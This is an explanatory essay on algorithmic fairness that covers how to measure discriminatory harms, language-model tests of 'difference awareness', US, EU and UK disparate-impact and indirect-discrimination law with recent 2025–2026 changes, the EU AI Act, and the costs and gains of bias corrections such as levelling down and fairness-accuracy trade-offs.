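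An appeals process reduces the harm only if people use it. Suppose 60 of the 240 appeal and 45 win. The other 195 are no better off, and they may include those with the least time or confidence to challenge a bank. The bank should therefore count successful appeals instead of just noting that an appeals process exists.

Disadvantage matters partly because people with less money and fewer alternatives lose more from the same refusal. If the bank has already included this larger loss in its estimate of the stakes, it should not count the loss again. It can still give separate weight to the effect on the group's position in society, which concerns Eidelson and Moreau.

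Some systems harm people by portraying them in a demeaning way, without denying them anything. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, recounts how a Facebook moderator found a post showing a Black child in a white family, captioned "a home is not a home without a pet". The moderator could not persuade a manager to remove it, apparently because no rule covered an insult that depended on the picture and the caption together. Nobody lost a loan or a job, so counting refusals would miss the harm. A better measure would include how many people saw the post, how degrading it was, and how long it stayed up. Deleting it would stop more people from seeing it but could not undo the insult to those who already had.

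The answers should not be averaged, because many small losses could then outweigh someone's wrongful imprisonment. A safer rule is to treat any harm that is both severe and hard to reverse as serious, however few people it affects, and to give the number of people affected more weight for other harms. By that rule, wrongly refused mortgages deserve a response even if only a few dozen occur a year, while slightly worse terms on small loans would need to affect many more people to deserve one.

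### When groups should get different treatment

Treating groups the same is sometimes the mistake. A shop that bans headwear can tell a job applicant to take off a baseball cap, but American law generally requires it to make an exception for a hijab. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested language models for the ability to recognise such cases, which they call "difference awareness". They found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks defined fairness as identical treatment, so a model could do well on them by ignoring group differences.

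Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. Half the questions in each set call for distinguishing between two groups, and the other half call for treating them alike. Four sets are descriptive, with questions that have factual answers, such as whether a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director by religion. The other four are normative, with questions that depend on values. One of these is whether it would be more harmful to assume that a man with a new briefcase or a man in a wheelchair had not understood the discussion at a lawyer's office.

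Each model gets two scores per set. The first is the share of the 1,000 questions calling for a distinction that it answers correctly. The second measures whether it makes distinctions only where it should:

second score = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where the groups should be treated alike)

A model that answers 700 of the first 1,000 questions correctly and wrongly distinguishes between the groups in 200 of the others scores 0.70 on the first measure and 700/900, or about 0.78, on the second. A model that guessed would score about a third on both.

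The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, which did best on popular fairness tests, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models were better at avoiding unwarranted distinctions between groups, but not at making warranted ones. When the researchers told three of the larger models to avoid bias, their scores for making warranted distinctions fell in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led models to distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

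Later work suggests that models may recognise more differences than these scores indicate. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models default to the simpler rule of equal treatment when they have to find the relevant difference and decide what follows from it at the same time. Separating the two steps significantly improved results across four benchmarks and ten models, including some with trillions of parameters.

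Answers to the factual questions are better evidence of a fault than answers to the normative ones. In one normative set, someone who knows all the facts may answer "no" when asked whether there should be more effort to increase a group's representation in an occupation, because they oppose affirmative action. Wang and colleagues accept that users may reject the values in these sets, and recommend choosing the relevant sets instead of averaging all eight. They acknowledge that half the sets are specific to the United States and that multiple-choice answers may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use.

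To decide when to distinguish between groups, they suggest the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. That could support extra help for an underrepresented group, but it does not explain the synagogue example, where the reason for distinguishing is religious. A more general test is to name the difference between the groups, explain why it matters to this decision, and check that the system treats the groups alike when the difference doesn't matter. The bank could pass this test if it gave a second review to applicants whose credit records were short because other lenders had turned their group away, but it would fail if it assumed that members of the minority were less honest.

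### When a system is bad for everyone

Suppose one fraud model wrongly accuses 10% of honest benefit claimants in each of two groups, and another wrongly accuses 2% in one group and 4% in the other. An auditor who looked only for disparities would approve the first model and object to the second, although both groups would be much better off with the second. Narayanan argues that the movement for algorithmic fairness has focused too much on such comparisons and too little on what institutions owe everyone.

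One of Narayanan's examples is COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Even if its error rates were the same for black and white defendants, courts that used it to detain people before trial would still be jailing them for crimes they might never commit. Narayanan cites a study in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only for someone who poses an extremely high risk of serious crime, and the researchers concluded that no existing tool can identify such people. If they are right, equal error rates would not make it acceptable to detain people based on their scores.

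Hiring tools are another example. Some score applicants on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon, and one video tool gave the same applicant a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. Narayanan thinks such tools demean applicants by making them perform for a machine, and says employers use them mainly for lower-paid work such as retail and call centres.

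Narayanan's argument is convincing about the missing checks but less so about the harm. A tool that scored people at random would give them all the same chance, as a lottery does. Applicants could still complain about the wasted effort and the indignity, but Narayanan gives no evidence of how they feel about either.

In other cases, the main fault is that people can't challenge a decision. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud based on flawed data, and have given them no chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, a scandal over one such system led the government to resign in 2021. Narayanan says it has been much harder to get institutions to offer meaningful appeals than to get them to fix statistical disparities, partly because appeals require staff and automation was supposed to save money.

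Narayanan accepts that looking for disparities has sometimes worked. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, Amazon abandoned a résumé screener that was biased by gender, and British police changed a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan also regards disparities as useful warning signs. For example, comparing Black and white patients revealed that the American hospital tool predicted spending instead of need. That fault could also hurt a white patient who was very ill but had spent little on care. Comparing groups can therefore reveal a problem that affects everyone, but only if the problem affects one group more than another.

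Narayanan also discusses Amazon's free same-day delivery. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in areas that had it. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but thinks that how far Amazon must make up for past injustice is a matter for democratic politics. This case does not show that disparity is the wrong question, because the objection is still that the service reached one group less than another, and the dispute is about what Amazon should do about it.

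Auditors can accept Narayanan's point and still compare groups if they first check that a system works, that its purpose is acceptable, and that people can challenge its decisions. The bank should confirm that its algorithm predicts repayment, and let applicants see and correct the records it uses. If the bank refused people because of false records they could not correct, it would wrong majority applicants too, and equal approval rates would not help them.

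## Checking what the law already requires

The law may require a company to remove a disparity that the company sees nothing wrong with, and the requirements differ from place to place. American, European and British law all forbid some rules that apply to everyone but put one group at a disadvantage. This is called disparate impact in America and indirect discrimination in Europe and Britain, and the person complaining does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Treating people worse because of a trait such as race or sex is a separate wrong with far fewer defences, called disparate treatment in America and direct discrimination in Europe and Britain.

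### A hiring tool under American law

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a hiring system that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic and late buses will make them late more often. The system will then put them at a disadvantage even if they are better employees in other respects.

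Suppose such a tool selects 300 of 600 applicants from the majority (50%) and 140 of 400 from an ethnic minority (35%). Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The main American law on this is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin in employment. The Supreme Court read disparate impact into it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test, although neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress put disparate impact into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps a claim now has.

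The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. An unbalanced workforce is not enough to show this. In 1989 the Supreme Court rejected a claim against an Alaskan salmon cannery that rested only on nonwhite workers holding a high share of its cannery jobs and a low share of its other jobs. The hiring tool's selection rates are much better evidence, if the tool rather than a recruiter made the selection.

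The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". This is easier for a job opening a nursery at seven in the morning than for one processing invoices at home. The employer also needs evidence that the tool predicts lateness. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a 2021 case in which a trucking company turned women down because of a test. Many of them had already done the work successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test was related to the job.

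Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Suppose the tool would select 280 majority applicants (47%) and 160 minority applicants (40%) if it ignored home addresses, and the people it chose would be late no more often. An employer who knew this and kept using the addresses would probably lose.

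The statute does not specify how large a disparity has to be. The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below the threshold as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The original tool falls below the threshold, at 70%, but the employer can still justify using it. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can also count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

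### The same tool in Europe and Britain

European Union directives define indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral rule or practice that would put people with a protected trait at a "particular disadvantage". Such a rule is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, which has nearly the same test, the rule must be a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

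The tool's selection rates would be good evidence of a disadvantage, but the applicant has to define the disadvantaged group carefully. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin. An applicant claiming ethnic discrimination must therefore show that the tool disadvantages a particular ethnic group, and a claim that it disadvantages immigrants in general could fail.

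The applicant does not have to explain the disadvantage. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority candidates passed a civil service promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that it was enough for the candidates to show that the test put them at a disadvantage. This helps people who challenge machine-learning models, which can produce a gap that even their developers can't explain.

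Having punctual staff is a legitimate aim, and the tool is an appropriate means if it predicts lateness. Necessity is the harder part for this employer, because ignoring home addresses would work just as well. The main differences from the American test are in who has to deal with the alternatives and what happens if the best alternative is slightly worse:

| | United States (Title VII) | European Union and Britain |
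|---|---|---|
| What the applicant shows | The tool causes a disparity | The tool puts the group at a particular disadvantage |
| The employer's defence | Job-relatedness and business necessity | A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim |
| Who deals with alternatives | The applicant must identify one that works as well | The employer must show that a less harmful one would not do |
| If ignoring addresses makes recruits late slightly more often | The employer has a strong defence | The court weighs the extra lateness against the harm to the minority |

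A European employer therefore has more reason to look for alternatives before anyone complains.

### What changed in Washington

Congress has not changed Title VII's disparate-impact provisions since 1991, but the executive branch now opposes them. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but it can change how federal agencies enforce it. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop disparate-impact theory. In December 2025 the Justice Department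 also removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money.

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, told the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. In its view, they press employers to make decisions based on race in order to avoid being sued. It concluded that Title VII forbids only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", and changed each of the three steps to fit:

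- The applicant must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and must support this from the start of the case.
- The employer needs only a rational business purpose, and common requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related.
- The applicant's alternative must work just as well, including on cost, and reasonable doubt about this favours the employer.

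This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company because Congress was concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), where the Supreme Court limited a voting rights law in a similar way. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, objects that *Callais* was about deliberately drawing an electoral district by race, while the employment provisions are neutral between races and forbid only unjustified impact.

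The presumption in the employer's favour is the weakest part of the memo, because the 1991 text requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job-related. The presumption would also matter most for algorithms. The Office of Legal Counsel complains that the guidelines demand up to 34 items of documentation to show that a test predicts performance, which is a burden on a small firm. But Burrows calls this part of the law one of the few legal incentives to check that automated hiring tools work. Few vendors let outsiders check them.

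Under the memo's reading, the lateness tool would easily pass the second step, since any employer has a rational interest in punctuality. The applicant could still win if the employer would lose nothing by ignoring addresses, because even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that refusing such an alternative suggests a discriminatory motive. If ignoring addresses meant that recruits were late slightly more often, the employer would win.

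The DOJ memo binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling, as National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains. Applicants can still sue, and judges can reject the memo's reasoning. The memo does not address age discrimination, which a different statute covers.

The EEOC has also moved to withdraw the *Uniform Guidelines*, including the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the final rule is planned for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027. The proposal then went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC says the plan would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management has already removed the guidelines from its federal hiring rules but still requires selection to be job-related.

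Withdrawing the guidelines would not change the three steps in the statute. Employers would lose a useful reference, because courts have long treated the guidelines' methods as the accepted way to prove that a test is job-related. National Law Review therefore advises employers to keep their validation records. The four-fifths rule would lose its official standing with the EEOC, but auditors could still use it as a rule of thumb, and courts could still consider it.

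### What states and cities require

State governments can enforce their own laws whatever the EEOC does. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Bias* (2026) reports that California's regulators apply existing discrimination law in full to automated hiring, so employers can't avoid liability by blaming the software. The state's regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from these systems for four years. They also treat whether an employer tested for bias as relevant evidence when an applicant sues.

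Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. The lateness tool's use of home addresses could therefore be illegal there even if a federal court accepted it. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish the ratios between groups' selection rates, but it sets no minimum ratio. An employer that recruits across the country has to meet the strictest of these rules or use different tools in different places.

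### The European AI Act

Discrimination law usually applies after somebody has lost out. The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before a system reaches the market. The strictest of these duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits.

Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If a system keeps learning after its release, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later decisions.

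Representative data would not have fixed the American hospital tool that predicted spending instead of need. The Act partly covers that kind of fault too, because developers must state what they assume the data measure. A developer would have to write down that spending stands for need, or that punctuality stands for being a good employee, and a regulator could challenge the assumption. But the Act sets no numerical limit, so it does not settle how large a disparity is acceptable.

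Checking for bias often requires data that European privacy law protects. An employer can usually compare men with women, or older with younger applicants, without special permission. Ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation are "special categories", which organisations may not use unless an exception applies. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, record why they needed them, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI without developing it. Anyone the original permission does not cover should check the amended Act before collecting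 such data.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement does not affect the anti-discrimination directives, so a rejected applicant can already bring a claim of indirect discrimination over the lateness tool.

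### Corrections that break the law

An employer can break the law by removing a disparity in the wrong way. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. The city feared a disparate-impact claim, so it threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this discriminated against those who had passed, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have been liable if it had kept them.

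Title VII also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, religion, sex or national origin. One of the simplest ways to equalise selection rates is to lower the minority's cut-off until the tool selects half of each group, but the employer would very probably break the law by doing so. Giving a model each applicant's ethnicity is also legally dangerous, even when it would make the predictions more accurate, as it can when an entrance test understates one group's ability.

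Changing the tool for everyone before using it is much safer. In *Ricci*, the court accepted that an employer may consider, while designing a test, how to give people of all races a fair opportunity. Ignoring home addresses fits that description, because the new rule is the same for all applicants and nobody loses a result they have already earned. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer would therefore be wise to record any other reasons for the change, such as evidence that addresses don't improve the prediction.

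The Supreme Court may soon clarify how far neutral corrections can go. On 19 October 2026, it agreed to hear a case about admissions to four selective schools in Montgomery County, Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). The share of Asian American pupils fell after the district began to take account of poverty at applicants' previous schools. A group of parents argues that the district designed this policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at Asian Americans' expense. Lower courts dismissed the claim because Asian Americans' share of admitted pupils was no lower than their share of applicants.

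The Supreme Court will decide whether people who say a neutral policy targeted them must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. The case is about intent in school admissions, so neither outcome would remove disparate impact from Title VII. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that it could still affect employment cases. A victory for the parents would make it easier to challenge a neutral rule adopted to help a disadvantaged group.

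European law also limits how bias can be corrected. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically gave women preference over equally qualified men in departments where women were underrepresented. British employers may favour a candidate with a protected trait over an equally qualified one if people with that trait are disadvantaged or underrepresented, but they may not do so routinely.

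### What the law leaves out

A system can pass all these tests and still treat people badly. A court might accept that a bank has a good business reason to refuse applicants with low incomes, but that would not answer Hellman's objection that the bank is making an earlier injustice worse.

Most discrimination laws also protect only listed traits. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that an AI system can sort people into new classes that don't correlate with any of those traits, which can be unfair if, for example, it reinforces social inequality. The lateness tool shows part of this problem. Poor applicants from the majority who live at the far end of the bus route also lose jobs because of it, but poverty is not a protected trait under Title VII or the Equality Act. If everyone at that end of the route belonged to the majority, the employer could keep the tool without breaking either law, even though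 the applicants would be no better off.

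## Weighing what a correction would gain and cost

If the law allows either choice, the owner of a biased system has to decide whether the benefits of reducing the bias outweigh the drawbacks. The decision is easy for the employer whose tool could ignore home addresses, because the new recruits would be just as punctual. Even then, 20 applicants from the minority would gain places that would otherwise have gone to 20 from the majority. Most corrections have greater drawbacks than this one, and these often fall on people who don't benefit from the correction.

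### Six responses

| Response | When it suits | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the label or the data | The records misstate what matters | Money, time and privacy |
| Retrain the model under a fairness constraint or with new weights | Training widens a gap that the owner wants to narrow | Accuracy on the recorded outcome, or equality on another measure |
| Change the cut-off for a flag | The scores are sound but lead to too many errors of one kind | More errors of the other kind, and legal risk if the cut-offs differ by group |
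| Narrow the use | The system works for some people or places only | Everyone else goes back to the older process |
| Change how people use the output | Staff misread the scores or follow them too readily | Staff time, slower decisions and the staff's own biases |
| Withdraw the system | Its purpose is unacceptable, or no other response works | Whatever good it did |

Amsterdam retrained its welfare model on reweighted data. Owners may prefer to change the cut-off because that is quick to do. The American hospital that predicted spending could have lowered the cut-off for Black patients in an afternoon, and more of them would have received extra care. But the scores would still have ranked patients within each group by predicted spending, so a very ill patient who rarely saw a doctor would have stayed near the bottom unless the model was retrained with a better label.

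Collecting better data can reduce people's privacy. To find out whether its records are worse for one ethnic group, an organisation has to know who belongs to that group, and European law restricts collecting that information. Withdrawing an algorithm also does harm if its replacement is worse. In the earlier tax office example, going back to a lottery would mean auditing 90 honest businesses instead of 70.

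### Levelling down

Suppose a flag in the earlier example of groups A and B starts a fraud investigation. If the office raised group B's false positive rate from 7.5% to 30% to match group A's, it would wrongly flag 180 more people in group B, and the precision of its flags in that group would fall from 70% to about 37%. Group A would gain nothing, because the office would still wrongly flag 150 of its members.

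Software can produce this result by random selection. To reach 30% without changing the number of cases it misses, the office could flag about 202 of the 800 people it had cleared in group B, chosen at random, and clear about 22 of the 200 it had flagged. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) examines whether it is moral to use random decisions and separate cut-offs for each group. A well-known method for equalising error rates after training uses both. If someone in group B asked why they were under investigation, the office might have to say that it had picked them at random to make two percentages match.

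Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue that many methods in fair machine learning level down in this way, either by making every group worse off or by bringing better-off groups down to the level of the worst-off. The harms they count include material losses, stigma and lost solidarity. They would replace strict equality with minimum standards. If the standard were a false positive rate of at most 15% in every group, group B would already meet it, and the office could comply only by treating group A better.

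One reply from defenders of equal error rates is that equality can be a duty about how an institution treats people, so breaching it can be wrong even if ending the breach benefits nobody. This explains why an innocent person in group A has a complaint about facing four times the risk. It is much less clear that wrongly investigating 180 more people in group B addresses that complaint.

Another reply is that group A might gain after all. If investigators visited both groups equally often, neighbours might stop treating a visit as a sign that people in group A are dishonest, and complaints from group B might force the office to buy a better tool. Both effects are possible, but the office would need evidence that they were likely and would have to weigh them against the 180 people.

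The best reply is that equalising error rates does not have to mean levelling down. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* defends doing it after training in some cases where base rates differ, even at the expense of calibration. Whether anyone gains depends on which group's decisions change. The last two rows of this table use invented figures:

| Change | Wrongly flagged in A | Wrongly flagged in B | Missed in A | Missed in B |
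|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 60 | 150 | 60 |
| Flag more people in B | 150 | 240 | 150 | 60 |
| Raise the cut-off in A | 75 | 60 | 250 | 60 |
| Collect better records on A | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

Raising the cut-off in group A spares 75 innocent people and lets 100 more fraudsters escape. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is worthwhile, but it does benefit someone. Better records reduce both kinds of error, though they leave the false positive rates unequal, at 20% and 7.5%.

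The office can then ask whether the records are worth the money. If they cost £40,000 and are used for four years, on 1,000 people from group A each year, they prevent 200 wrongful investigations at £200 each. That is cheap if an investigation stops someone's benefits for a month. If it only means filling in another form, the office might do more good by spending the money elsewhere.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

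The usual objection to fairness corrections is that they make predictions worse. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, sets out the mathematics behind it. Let H be all the models a developer could choose, C the ones that satisfy some fairness constraint, and L(h) the prediction error of a model h. Since every model in C is also in H,

lowest L(h) in C ≥ lowest L(h) in H

A shorter list of models can't contain a better one than the full list does. Corbett-Davies and colleagues made a similar argument about bail in 2017. If a court can detain only 100 people and its risk scores are correct, it prevents the most crime by detaining the 100 with the highest scores. Any fairness rule that changes who is detained replaces a higher-risk person with a lower-risk one.

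But the inequality allows the two sides to be equal, so it does not show that there is any loss. Rodolfa and colleagues (2021), whom Fazelpour cites, tested models for public policy problems in areas such as education and housing, and found that they could reduce disparities with a negligible loss of accuracy. The size of the loss therefore has to be measured in each case, and the measure of accuracy has to be assessed too. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, points out that accuracy is always relative to the outcome somebody chose to predict. When researchers changed the label for the hospital's model, it became less accurate about spending and more accurate about illness.

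Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, apply this argument to the COMPAS data. They trained a series of models, from the most accurate to one that rated almost equal shares of Black people and others as high risk. Measured against the risk ratings in the original data, the most equal model was 31% less accurate for Black people and 4.5% less accurate for everyone else. They then compared both models with records of who was rearrested within two years:

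| | Most accurate model | Most equal model |
|---|---|---|
| Black people wrongly rated high risk | 63 | 2 |
| Others wrongly rated high risk | 27 | 1 |
| Black people rated low risk but rearrested | 107 | 250 |
| Others rated low risk but rearrested | 124 | 171 |

Total errors rose from 321 to 424, so accuracy fell by this measure. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the measure is biased. They cite figures in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of people who use illegal drugs. COMPAS also counts any new misdemeanour or felony, while a judge deciding on bail cares mostly about violent crime. Some of the people the equal model "missed" may therefore have done nothing that would justify keeping them in jail.

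This is a good reason to distrust the measured loss, but it does not show that there was no real loss. They also argue that anyone who thinks COMPAS is biased about real offending should expect the constrained model to predict real offending at least as accurately. But a constraint can correct too much. Suppose the true rates of offending in two groups are 45% and 40%, but the arrest records show 55% and 40%. Equal selection rates would remove the whole 15-point gap, although the records created only 10 points of it. Bias against Black people in arrests also can't explain why the equal model missed 47 more people who were not Black.

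Most of the equal model's effect comes from rating 277 fewer people as high risk. It spared 87 people a wrong high-risk rating but missed 190 more who were rearrested. If the records are accurate, a judge should prefer it only if wrongly detaining someone is more than about 2.2 times as bad as releasing someone who is later rearrested. Many people would accept that ratio, especially for minor offences. But the court could have made a similar trade-off by raising the cut-off for everyone, so these figures do not isolate what was lost by making the model equal.

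Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also describe a mortgage study by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou, in which a fairness constraint cut the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. The model approved 12,494 Black applicants instead of 4,722, and it also approved about 9,000 more of the other applicants, which is the reverse of levelling down. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by about 15 points for Black applicants.

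The false positive rate also rose by 362%. A false positive here is an applicant whom the model approved but a lender had turned down. The data show which applications lenders approved but not which borrowers repaid, so nobody knows how many of these applicants would have defaulted. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the lender would have lost money, or whether the new borrowers would have been better off.

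### A correction that stalled

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested a correction that works on one decision at a time. The audit replaces an applicant's sex, race and age group with those of the favoured group, scores the applicant again, and flags the decision if it changes. Barach had no access to a real hiring system, so the test used a model that Barach trained and American census records, in which an income above $50,000 stood in for being worth hiring.

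The model selected women at 0.078 times the rate of men. Reversing every flagged decision raised that ratio to 0.449 and the ratio for race from 0.386 to 0.582, both still well below the four-fifths threshold. Barach explains that education and working hours, which count as legitimate qualifications in the audit, are correlated with sex and race. Removing the direct effect of sex therefore leaves its indirect effect through education and working hours in place.

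The records also show a gap between the groups, with 10.9% of women and 30.4% of men having high incomes, a ratio of 0.36. The model made this gap much worse because it selected only people who probably had a high income. If each woman in a group had a 30% chance of a high income, it rejected them all, although three in ten did earn that much. The corrected ratio is already higher than the one in the records, so anyone who wants to reach four-fifths has to argue that the records are a bad guide to who deserves a job, which is easy to do when the records are of income.

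The improvement to 0.449 is also less attractive than it looks. The audit flagged 8.0% of decisions, but only 0.9% were rejections that would become selections. The other 7.1% must have been selections that would become rejections. Reversing every flagged decision would cut the share of people selected from 12.8% to about 6.6%. By these figures, women's selection rate would rise from about 1.4% to 3.6%, while men's would fall from about 18% to 8%. If the correction had only turned rejections into selections, the ratio could not have risen above about 0.23. A real employer would presumably fill the empty places, and the result would depend on how it chose the replacements.

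Barach recommends sending flagged decisions to human reviewers instead of reversing them automatically. If reviewers checked the 5% of decisions that the protected traits affected most, they would find 55% of the applicants who had lost out because of those traits, compared with 6% if they picked cases by group membership. For the 14,653 decisions in the test, they would find about 70 of these applicants in about 730 reviews. An employer could estimate the cost of those reviews and compare it with the value of giving each of these applicants a fair hearing.

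### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Before accepting any loss of accuracy, an owner should look for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity. American lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. Emily Black and colleagues, whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite, argue that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate solutions, and that developers should be responsible for searching among them.

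Models tend to agree about clear cases and disagree about borderline ones. Suppose one lender's model relies on how long people have lived at their address, and another relies on whether they paid their rent on time. Each is wrong about 200 of 2,000 applicants, so both are 90% accurate. The first makes 60 mistakes in group A and 140 in group B, perhaps because people in group B move more often, while the second makes 100 in each group.

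The second model is as accurate as the first, but switching to it leaves some applicants worse off. When the total number of mistakes stays the same, 40 fewer in group B means 40 more in group A. The lender can avoid this only by finding a model that is more accurate overall or that replaces serious mistakes with less serious ones.

There is also a limit to how much a search can achieve. Suppose two groups of 1,000 have base rates of 50% and 20%. A perfect model would select 500 people from one and 200 from the other, a gap of 30 percentage points. Each mistake can change the gap by at most a tenth of a point. A model that is 98% accurate makes 40 mistakes among the 2,000 people, so even if all of them narrowed the gap, it would still be 26 points. A model that is 80% accurate makes 400 mistakes, which is more than enough to close it. With two groups of equal size,

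largest possible change in the selection gap = 2 × error rate

A search can therefore turn up the most alternatives where predictions are poor. COMPAS is right only about 65% of the time, so the court could expect to find models of similar accuracy with very different disparities.

The owner starts a search by setting the largest loss of accuracy it will accept and choosing the disparity it wants to reduce. Fazelpour defines acceptable models as those with an error within some small amount of the lowest error. The developer then trains many candidates with different inputs, labels, weights and types of model, and discards those that lose more accuracy than the limit allows. The remaining models must also go through the other checks, because a model with a smaller gap between men and women may treat older women worse.

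The model with the smallest measured gap needs a new test on people who weren't part of the search. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 5 points, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest measured gap will be about zero by luck. Without a new test, the owner would announce that it had removed the bias, though the true gap would still be 5 points.

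### Choosing among the best compromises

If no available model is best on every objective, the developer can still discard any model that another dominates. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The models that remain are Pareto optimal, a standard idea that *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* (Champion, 2025) applies to this choice.

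Champion compares two ways to find such models. A guided search starts with someone's priorities, such as the most accurate model with a gap of at most 2 points. An unguided search maps many compromises before anyone chooses one. Neither was consistently better in tests that predicted income from census data. The unguided search found better compromises in some parts of the trade-off when the aim was to reduce disparity by sex, and the guided search did so when the aim was to reduce disparity by race.

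Performance does not settle the choice, so Champion considers what else people might value. A guided search is quicker for owners who already know what they want. An unguided search offers a finer range of options and is easier to update when new data arrive. It can also reveal a "knee", a point where a small further improvement on one objective would suddenly make another much worse. That can help people who don't know how much accuracy they would give up, although rescaling the objectives can move the knee.

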